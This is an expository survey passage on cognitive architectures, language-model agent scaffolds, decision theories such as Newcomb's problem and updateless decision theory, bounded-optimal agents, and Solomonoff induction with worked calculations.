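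In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "Standard Model of the Mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition, to record what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, share. It has modules for perception and movement, a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and experiences, and another for skills. The modules run independently and communicate almost entirely through working memory. In each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in humans, the skill memory selects one action. Planning and language have no separate modules and come from long sequences of these cycles. Learning changes the contents of the memories but never the connections between modules. The model's first assumption is that this machinery supports bounded rationality, not optimality.

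Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence for the convergence between architectures. Their doubt seems justified, because the designs are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the shared design is right. Laird and Rosenbloom were both students of Newell at Carnegie Mellon University, where Anderson also developed ACT-R. Brain data are a better test because they don't depend on the designers' training. In *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Stocco, Laird and colleagues looked for support in such data, though even a good match would be evidence only about human brains.

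### Copycat and control without a centre

Soar and ACT-R both select one action in each cycle. Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built to make analogies, has no such central decision. It works on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl.

Copycat has a workspace for the letters, a network of permanent concepts such as "successor" and "last", and a code-rack, which holds many small programs called codelets. One codelet might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, and another might propose that the a in one string corresponds to the i in the other. The program repeatedly draws a codelet from the rack at random, favouring the more urgent ones, and runs it. Codelets build structures, break up rival structures and add new codelets to the rack. They also activate concepts in the network, and active concepts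 make related codelets more likely to run. A number called the temperature falls as the structures begin to fit together, which makes the choices less random.

The puzzle "abc changes to abd, so what does xyz change to?" is harder because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet. The program sometimes drops its first interpretation and detects that a and z are at opposite ends of the alphabet. If a corresponds to z, then "last letter" becomes "first letter" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", which gives wyz. No codelet contains this plan, and Hofstadter and Mitchell, in *The Copycat Project*, describe the program's behaviour as a statistical result of many small actions. The *Metacat Home Page*, about a successor program, compares it to that of an ant colony.

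Copycat's letter puzzles are a small test case for analogy-making in general. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* gives the example of someone who hears about a four-hour flight delay in Boston and is reminded of a six-hour train stop in Providence. Copycat supports only part of Hofstadter's view of the mind as a strange loop. It shows that a program can make a subtle choice without a central planner, but its programmers wrote the codelets and concepts by hand, and it keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next.

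### Specialised parts or one universal predictor

Solomonoff induction has one memory, the complete record of observations, and one operation, updating the weights of all computable explanations. It needs no separate stores of facts, skills and experiences, because its hypotheses already include every regularity that a program can express. A cognitive architecture instead has several specialised memories and a rule for selecting the next step. Nobody claims that its parts are optimal. Under ACT-R's formula for memory, for instance, a person who never uses a fire exit gradually forgets where it is, however important that knowledge may become.

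Cognitive architectures have the advantage that they can be run. Laird reports that Soar can complete a decision in about 50 milliseconds, even with millions of items in its long-term memories. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in a restricted form of ordinary language. Architectures can also be compared with people in detail. In the Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and must find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The best Soar model of this test accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the problems. This is an impressive result, but it comes from the best of several models, and difficulty is only one aspect of how people solve the problems.

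The weakness of cognitive architectures is their lack of generality. Laird rated Soar on fifteen capabilities that he thought a human-like agent needs, and gave it eight passes, five partial passes and two fails. After forty years of work, he still felt that something essential was missing. He reasoned that a few successful demonstrations of a capability such as learning do not prove that an agent can learn whatever it needs to, and that Soar cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and some innate knowledge to broad competence. Rosie needs close human guidance to make much progress, and cannot form new abstract concepts without help. This is a serious problem for a system proposed as the core of an agent, which mainly has to acquire methods. When programmers supply most of the knowledge, as they did with the 8,000 or more rules of a Soar system that simulated military pilots, much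 of the intelligence comes from them.

A universal predictor would not need anyone to anticipate which concepts matter, and theorems limit how much its initial ignorance can add to its prediction errors. But those theorems concern an ideal that no machine can run, so they support using universal prediction as a standard for judging other predictors. People's response times and error patterns, by contrast, are evidence about how human cognition works. An argument that universal prediction is the core of a real mind would need a version that runs in reasonable time and keeps a useful part of the theorems' guarantee.

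The choice between an elegant core and a practical one is partly a matter of degree, because some designs fall in between. Sigma, which Paul Rosenbloom developed with Abram Demski and others, uses a single kind of probabilistic network, the factor graph, for both symbolic and statistical reasoning. It replaces many special mechanisms with one general form of inference, but does not try to consider every computable hypothesis.

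### Where the core of a language-model agent lies

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To turn one into an agent, engineers put a program around it, called a scaffold, runtime or harness. The program writes the model's input, including the user's request and a list of available tools. The model might output a request to search the web. The program then runs the search, adds the results to the next input, and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. It may also store notes, limit permissions and retry failed steps.

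Such an agent has two candidates for a core, the network's parameters and the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the agent by both, writing θ for the parameters and Σ for the scaffold, which jointly determine what the agent does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) instead defines an agent by a loop of perceiving, keeping track of the situation, deciding, acting and adjusting to feedback, regardless of what carries out each step. This is a reasonable way to decide what counts as an agent, but it leaves open what the core is.

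We can approach that question by swapping the parts. A strong network moved to another runtime with similar tools can still write French and debug code, but most of these abilities disappear if we put a much weaker network into the original runtime. A simple loop around a network is therefore no more of a core than a bare scheduler is. A runtime that determines what to remember, when to plan and how to recover from errors is a better candidate, since Soar's architecture does these jobs.

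The answer also depends on whether the network is being trained or has been released. During training, the network's parameters change, while its layout and the procedure that adjusts the parameters stay fixed. After release, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the agent learns by adding to its input or its stored notes. The network that training produced then carries out this later learning. Whether such a network approximates universal prediction is a separate, empirical question.

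*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is mainly about where control is located. It calls the boundary between the learned network and the engineered runtime the "Cartesian cut", which recalls Descartes' division of mind from body. In a language-model agent, anything the runtime keeps track of reaches the network only as text or another symbolic format. In the brain, by contrast, prediction developed to serve action, and the parts that predict are densely connected to those that control muscles and store memories.

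With this boundary, a network trained on human writing starts with a large stock of human methods, and engineers can log its requests, restrict its tools and check its results. But small changes to the input format can alter the agent's behaviour, and a poor runtime can make a network look less capable than it is. The paper says designers can move the boundary by keeping more control outside, with people deciding whether to act on a system's advice, or by training the system to handle memory, planning and recovery itself. It predicts a gradual shift toward the second approach, as training on the outcomes of long tasks teaches networks when to use a tool or stop. That would make the network a better candidate for the core but leave outsiders fewer points at which to intervene.

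Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, go further and make the location of control a test of agency. They call a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning are internal. In their view, only agentive systems have genuine agency. According to the comment that accompanied the paper's release, better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

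This test would be hard to apply strictly. A pilot who follows a checklist depends on a procedure that other people wrote, but nobody concludes that she isn't an agent. Anyone can also make a runtime "internal" by counting it as part of the system. The architecture that Xing and colleagues propose itself has several parts, including a separately trained world model, which predicts the results of actions. They seem to care whether the system learned its control structure or engineers wrote it by hand, which is easier to check than whether something is inside the system.

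A separate world model may restore a modest guarantee. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) reports that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any existing policy makes the policy no worse, and improves it wherever simulation finds an improvement. Most of the difficulty is in making the model accurate enough, since simulation with a bad model will also find improvements that don't exist.

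Some engineers reverse the usual arrangement. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, Soar runs the decision cycle and queries a language model only when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a rule, so Soar doesn't have to repeat the query. The language model supplies knowledge and Soar learns from it, but a bad answer may also become a lasting rule.

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with eight families of modern runtimes and 42 more specialised systems. They found that modern agents have many of the old mechanisms for memory, recovery from failure and the use of resources, often without documented borrowing. This is somewhat better evidence of convergence than the Standard Model offers, but the convergence is among engineers, who may have absorbed the older ideas without citing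 them. Agents inventing these mechanisms unprompted would be stronger evidence. Fan and Lan also found no system in their sample that combined Soar's impasses, isolated substates and learning from the result. CogRec, which was not in the sample, has all three because it uses Soar itself.

### Agents in separate pieces

Agency involves at least four ingredients that can come from different places: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. The search for a core usually assumes that an agent is a single thing with all four, as a person is. A woman making tea wants tea, knows where the kettle is, works out that she must go downstairs, and has legs and hands. But a navigation app plans a route to a destination that the driver chooses, and the executor of a will plans and acts to achieve the goals of someone who has died. An AI system could divide the work further,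 with a written goal, one network to interpret the situation, another to plan, and ordinary software to act.

The main doubt is whether the pieces would stay separate. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to rob it, so planning for a goal does not require having that goal. It may still be hard to train a powerful general planner that doesn't develop its own aims, which could distort its plans.

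If the ingredients are separable, each may depend on a different mechanism, and a theory that fits one need not fit the others. Solomonoff induction would supply at most awareness, since it forecasts observations but has no goals and does not choose between actions. Hutter's AIXI adds a reward to pursue and a rule for planning, which makes it a proposal for a whole agent.

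## Best action, best policy, best agent

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions. A designer might instead want the rule that works best when others know the agent follows it, or the best machine to build. These goals have different solutions if other people can find out how the agent decides, or if the machine can break or run out of time. Wyeth therefore distinguishes action theory, policy theory and agent theory. This distinction concerns what a theory optimises, whereas his levels of analysis separate ideals from mechanisms.

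An action theory is about the best action. It treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world and assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does. Chess fits this well, because a good move is equally good whether the player found it by calculation or by luck. Most of economics rests on action theory, and so does reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. Wyeth considers AIXI arguably its general solution.

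A policy theory is about the best decision rule when others may know the rule and respond to it directly. For example, a woman who can tell that her husband would cheat if he had the chance may leave him before he does anything.

An agent theory is about the best physical agent to build. Here the environment can also affect the agent's program and hardware, as when a person decides badly after a sleepless night. The best thing to build may not be intelligent. In Wyeth's example, the world is about to flood, and the best thing to build might be a boat.

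Wyeth describes the three levels as rungs of a ladder, with action theory at the top because it simplifies the most, and agent theory at the bottom because it is the most realistic and the hardest to analyse. Advice for humans mostly belongs near the top, since people can choose their actions and perhaps their habits but cannot rewire their brains.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which theories of choice disagree. An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

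Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. If it takes only box B, the box is probably full, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, box B is probably empty, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice can cause, and its choice can't change whether the money is already in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so such agents get $11,000 on average.

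*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) expresses the difference as a choice of weights. Both kinds of agent average over the possible hidden states s of the world, here "full" and "empty". An evidential agent weights each state by P(s | a), its probability given the action a, and a causal agent by P(s), its probability regardless of the action. With these prizes, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is far below 99%. Everitt and colleagues point out that spouses, employers and parents often predict people much better than chance. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that the paper cites, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

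Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The theory recommends taking one box, as evidential decision theory does, but for a different reason. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so her forecast matches the agent's choice just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. When the agent imagines taking one box, it also imagines that the predictor expected this. Taking one box is therefore again worth $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000.

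The evidential and functional theories disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and also makes people fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but doing so is evidence that the agent is already infected. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, so it loses some pleasure without improving its health. A causal agent pets it. So does a functional agent, because the parasite has no model of anyone's decisions.

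### Whether the theories compete

Wyeth thinks part of this dispute comes from comparing theories at different levels. Causal decision theory evaluates actions, while evidential decision theory sometimes evaluates policies. Everitt and colleagues found that evidential decision theory can be extended to a series of choices in two natural ways. The agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it pays for the test. If it treats its whole plan as evidence, it reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the test. Causal decision theory has only one extension, because a causal agent never treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden state.

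A causal agent can also judge an action and a policy differently. Everitt and colleagues let the agent buy a contract for $300,000 before the predictor makes her forecast. The contract fines the agent $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. A causal agent signs, because the fine will make it prefer one box and the predictor, who is 99% accurate, will probably foresee this. It ends up with $690,000 on average instead of $11,000. So before the forecast, the causal agent agrees that it is better to be someone who takes one box, but without a contract it would still take both boxes afterwards.

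In Newcomb's problem, Wyeth would take one box because the predictor may work by running a simulation. He sees about a 50% chance that he is the simulated copy, whose choice causes the box to be full. This reasoning does not rely on evidential decision theory, and if he knew that he was not in a simulation, he would take both boxes. But someone designing an agent for a world with many such predictors should design it to take one.

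A defender of functional decision theory would reply that Newcomb's problem is a fair test of how to act. The predictor responds only to the choice she expects, so anyone who predictably leaves box A behind gets the million, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They accept that every theory fails in some unfair cases, such as when a mind reader pays only people who follow a rival theory. They also use the contract to object that causal decision theory advises agents to stop using it for future problems of this kind, which makes it a poor candidate for the correct theory of choice.

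This reply is good for the original problem but weaker when both boxes are transparent. The predictor then fills box B if she expects that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. A functional agent leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million. It gets the million because of how it would act in a situation that might never have arisen, which is a feature of its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in footnotes that their preferred version of the theory selects whole policies, so Wyeth is right to put that version at the policy level.

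The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also separates the question of what to do from that of what to build. Suppose paying a blackmailer $1 once would save you from ruin, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A functional agent may refuse, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but you already have been. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want an agent that resists blackmail, but the engineer could build one by giving a causal agent enough pride to prefer ruin for both itself and the blackmailer over paying.

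Functional decision theory is also incomplete, as its supporters acknowledge. Its agents suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply that box B is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims, some of which must be false, and that people have some skill at thinking about how others predict them.

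The ladder therefore resolves only part of the disagreement. It explains how someone can build an agent to take one box and still think that taking both is the better action. But the theories still conflict over what a person standing in front of the boxes should do.

### The best program for a machine

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard for agents that takes computing time into account. A chess program that searched every line of play would lose on time long before it found the best move. They argued that designers control programs, not actions, and should look for the best program that a given machine can run:

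l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the agent's average score. A program that achieves the maximum V is bounded-optimal. Such a program always exists, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though finding it is a separate problem.

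The smallest example has three decision procedures. The quickest takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 points, the next takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, and a procedure that hasn't finished by then scores nothing. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. The best program changes on a machine twice as fast, where the slowest procedure needs only 3.5 seconds and averages 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, against 0.375 for the middle one.

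Running several procedures in turn can also help, because an answer is then always ready. In a model of a mail-sorting machine, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the ideal sorting speed, with no extra computing power.

### The best agent for a universe

A bounded-optimal program runs on a machine that the environment cannot read or modify. Orseau and Ring removed this protection in two steps, first letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, then having it carry out the agent's computations as well. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that any intelligent program we write will be part of the world and computed by it.

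In this framework, which they call space-time embedded intelligence, the designer chooses only the agent's initial contents π₁, up to a fixed number of bits. The value of a history is then

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

The sum runs over everything the agent might become at step t. The term ρ is the probability that the universe turns the agent into π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial setting with the highest value.

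One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is whatever pattern the designer puts in a small square, and it scores for every step that its "heart", one part of the pattern, survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern may be one that detects and avoids them. After the first step, nothing in the grid marks where the agent ends and the world begins.

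Wyeth objects that the answer then depends on the details of the machine or the universe. The best agent in the Game of Life probably looks nothing like the best agent on the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Even on ordinary hardware, the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. Orseau and Ring admitted that we know too little about ρ, their symbol for the universe we live in. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), added that their framework provides no way to work it out from observations. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes the dependence explicit. It models the environment as a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, which both simulates the agent and serves as the reference for measuring how complex the agent's behaviour is.

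Russell and Subramanian anticipated part of the objection and defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, once the problems are hard enough, the program running on a machine faster by some fixed factor does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the true deadline. The looser standard makes small differences in speed unimportant, but it doesn't help if the laws of physics are different.

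Orseau and Ring noted a more basic limit. Once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent, some environment rewards all agents except that one. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude such an environment as unfair, but an agent theory cannot, since real people may well decide to shut down one particular program.

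### Three tests of usefulness

Wyeth proposed three tests for whether a theory of intelligence will be useful in practice. The first is whether its definitions are robust to arbitrary choices. Turing machines pass, because changing the number of symbols on the tape does not change which functions are computable. The second, which he calls self-optimisation, is whether experience can correct whatever the theory leaves open. Bayesian reasoning usually passes, since people with different priors tend to agree after seeing enough of the same evidence. The third is whether the theory has a smooth version. Modern machine learning adjusts millions of numbers by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number affects the score. This works only if the score changes smoothly.

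Action theory does best. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction passes the first two tests as a theory of prediction, and that the training of today's language models amounts to a smooth version of it. AIXI does less well because a bad choice of universal machine can ruin its performance, and the proofs that it learns to act well cover only restricted sets of environments.

Wyeth knows of no practical use for any policy theory. Functional decision theory needs a way to work out which other systems' choices are linked to one's own, and it has no known smooth version. Agent theory fails the first test for the reasons above and the second because the best agent on average over many universes may not work in ours, and so may never get the chance to learn. Evolving agents in a physics simulator comes close to agent theory in practice, but simulators never match the world exactly, and Wyeth thinks these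 methods have fallen far behind.

The verdict on agent theory is a little harsh. Russell and Subramanian proved that, for simple tasks with deadlines, a system can learn decision procedures from experience and assemble them into a program close to the bounded-optimal one. The third test also depends on current technology, and Wyeth admits that he doesn't know why smooth optimisation works so much better. More importantly, all three tests measure usefulness to an engineer. Functional decision theory could fail all of them and still be right about Newcomb's problem. Wyeth also acknowledges that he may be biased, because he fears there is no hope of building safe AI if it requires solving the lower rungs.

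### Updateless decision theory

Many arguments for Bayesian reasoning appeal to consistency. Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, and updating by Bayes' rule keeps new beliefs consistent with old ones. Wyeth considers consistency a powerful standard, but in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* he argues that it can also prevent learning. His example is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

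The usual motivation is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had described a few months earlier. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay at that point, although they would have agreed to before the toss.

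An updateless agent pays. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the version that selects whole policies. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every possible history E of the world. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best mapping f and then follows it forever.

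Such an agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the agent forecasts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Under the best mapping, it forecasts red with probability 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, as Bayes' rule requires. The prior causes the trouble, because the agent judges every mapping by what it believed at the start. Wyeth asks how early that start should be. Some supporters would go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe.

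Dai's theory also uses the agent's early beliefs about mathematics. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. An agent that has not yet calculated the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2 and adopts a policy of paying. If the digit is even, the agent will still pay $100 every time the predictor asks, even after calculating the digit and seeing that it could never have been odd. Wyeth objects that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

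A supporter could answer that paying was the best policy given what the agent knew. Dai suggested that a general theory should by default care about all mathematical structures, as if they all existed. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that they do, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete the others. He concedes that a carefully designed prior might make almost every early commitment look bad until the agent is well informed, but nobody has constructed such a prior.

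Wyeth tentatively proposes instead an evidential agent that chooses its future policy using everything it knows at the time. It would do well against predictors that it had time to anticipate, and it would not bind itself to beliefs that it has already corrected. But if it can modify itself as soon as it is switched on, it may lock in bad commitments while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth answers that no decision theory makes this safe, and that a new agent should not be able to modify itself unless its makers can undo the changes and restart it.

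## Solomonoff induction and AIXI defined

Every agent in the previous section needed a prior, and much of the dispute over updateless agents was about how much to trust it. Bayes' rule describes how to revise probabilities but not which ones to start with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for any problem that can be written as a sequence of bits, and prediction from that prior is called Solomonoff induction.

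Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates the difficulty with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, because these are the odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, followed by 33. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Solomonoff made both principles exact by treating explanations as computer programs and counting shorter programs as simpler.

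### Random programs

Imagine a universal machine that reads its program from one tape, a bit at a time, and writes its output on another. It never goes back on either tape, so it can't erase what it has written. Someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin for every bit and lets the machine run, possibly forever. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

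M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p with U(p) = x*

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. U(p) = x* means that the machine U has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x, and that anything may follow x in the output. Each extra bit halves the chance that coin tosses will produce a given program, so a program of n bits has weight 2^(−n).

No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so the sum never counts the same coin tosses twice. If 10 and 101 were both in the sum, a tape beginning 101 would contribute to both terms. The programs 0, 10 and 110 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 add up to 7/8. The weights of any set of programs that meets the condition add up to at most 1.

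A C program that prints 1s forever needs 28 characters. Legg estimates that one printing the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. Each character takes eight bits, so each extra one divides the program's weight by 256, and the prior therefore strongly favours the sequence of 1s.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. It is small for a string of a million 1s, but for most strings it is about as large as the string itself. Because no program can be the beginning of another, at most 2^(n−10) programs are ten or more bits shorter than n, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program that short. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced this measure as a step towards his prior. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently soon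 afterwards. M adds up every program that produces x, not only the shortest.

To predict the next bit, one divides. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

### Two hypotheses worked by hand

Suppose a toy machine has only two instructions. One is 3 bits long and makes the machine print 1s forever. The other is 5 bits long and makes it copy the rest of the input tape to the output. The bits on the tape are fair coin tosses, so the copied output is a sequence of fair coin tosses. "Always 1" therefore has weight 2^(−3), and "fair coin" has weight 2^(−5).

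Before any data, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "always 1". The machine then prints eight 1s, which were certain under "always 1" but had a probability of only 2^(−8) under "fair coin". Multiplying each weight by the probability of the data gives:

always 1: 2^(−3) × 1 = 2^(−3)

fair coin: 2^(−5) × 2^(−8) = 2^(−13)

The odds are now 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The next bit is a 1 with probability (1,024 × 1 + 1 × 1/2) / 1,025, or about 0.9995.

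The copying instruction is also an example of how a machine that follows fixed rules can represent chance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) explains that some programs in M specify their output completely, while others consist of code followed by random bits that the code uses to draw samples. A program for a biased coin or a day's weather can work this way.

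### The prior as an average over hypotheses

We can read the toy calculation as a sum over programs or as a weighted average of two probability distributions. The full prior also has both forms. As an average, it is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

The sum runs over every lower-semicomputable semimeasure ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that outputs ν's index in a fixed list of them.

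A semimeasure is like a probability distribution over bit sequences, except that it allows a sequence to stop. Under an ordinary distribution, the next bit must be 0 or 1, so the probability of a string x equals the probability of x0 plus that of x1. Under a semimeasure, the probability of x need only be at least this sum. The difference is the probability that the machine prints x and then runs forever without printing another bit.

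A function is lower-semicomputable if some program can produce estimates of it that never decrease and converge to the true value. There may be no way to find out how close the latest estimate is. For a computable distribution, by contrast, a program can calculate each probability to any requested accuracy.

Legg gives the theorem that M and ξ agree to within a constant factor that is the same for every string. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) strengthens this by showing that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors if we are free to choose the universal machine in the definition of M and the weights in the average.

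Leaky distributions, or semimeasures, are a strange choice for a theory of prediction, and Solomonoff's 1964 paper also considered an average over computable distributions alone. But no program can list exactly those distributions, because it would have to work out which machines eventually stop printing. Around 1970 Leonid Levin included the leaky distributions as well. A program can list this larger set, and the average over the set is itself a member of it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers semimeasures mainly a formal device and asks why we should not return to the simpler average if the ideal predictor is incomputable anyway. The question is fair, since the convergence theorem below holds for both averages.

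The full prior gives a 0 a much higher probability than the toy does, because the toy leaves out almost every possible explanation. After eight 1s, the full prior still includes a program that prints 1s up to step 20 and then a 0, another that prints 1s up to step 21 and then a 0, and so on without end. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) showed that after n 1s the probability of a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. When n is 1,000, this is at least about 1 in 100,000, again up to a constant factor, compared with about 2^(−1003) in the toy.

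The probability of a 0 also falls unevenly. The number 2^20 has a shorter description than most numbers near it, so a 0 is more likely after 2^20 ones than after a typical nearby number of ones. Hutter admits that this looks odd but points out that real events cluster at special numbers. For example, people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000.

Even so, under the full prior, the probability of a general law can approach 1 as evidence accumulates, which is impossible under some standard priors. Suppose we consider all proportions of black ravens from 0 to 1 equally likely. After we observe 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next 1,000 are also black is only 1,001/2,001, or about a half. The probability that all future ravens are black is zero, however many we observe, because a proportion of exactly 100% had zero prior probability. The universal prior gives "always 1" positive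 weight, so its probability can rise with the evidence.

### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these forecasts become accurate whenever the data come from a computable distribution, even though the forecaster isn't given that distribution. Let μ be the distribution and K its complexity. The proof has three steps.

The first is a property called dominance. The true distribution μ is one of the hypotheses in the average, and none of the other terms is negative, so for every string x

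ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

In the toy, for instance, the total weight on a run of 1s never drops below 1/8, however long the run.

Next, we rearrange this and take logarithms, which gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K ln 2. Averaging over the strings of length n that μ might produce gives the relative entropy:

D_n = Σ μ(x) × ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K ln 2

Relative entropy is the extra surprisal that a forecaster using ξ should expect over n steps, compared with one who knows μ. It is at most K bits for every n, so the bound also holds for an infinite sequence.

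Finally, D_n is the sum of the extra surprisal expected at each step. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the forecast is q, the extra surprisal at that step is at least 2(p − q)². For example, forecasting 0.6 for a fair coin costs 0.0204 on average, just over 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The total expected squared error is therefore at most half of D_n:

Σ E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ D_n/2 ≤ (K ln 2)/2

Here ξ_t and μ_t are the forecast and true probabilities at step t, and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The same result holds for M, with a constant added to K.

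If the shortest description of the source is 1,000 bits long, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 347. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so in expectation there are fewer than about 34,700 such errors in the infinite sequence. This bound holds even if the forecaster has no information about the kind of source. A related bound in Hutter's paper is much tighter for deterministic sources. If the shortest program for such a source has 1,000 bits, the forecaster assigns the correct bit a probability below 1/2 on at most 1,386 steps.

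Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose a guesser loses one point for each wrong guess, and someone who knew the 1,000-bit source would lose a million points on average over some period. By Hutter's bound, someone who always guesses the bit to which ξ assigns the higher probability would lose at most about 7.6% more on average.

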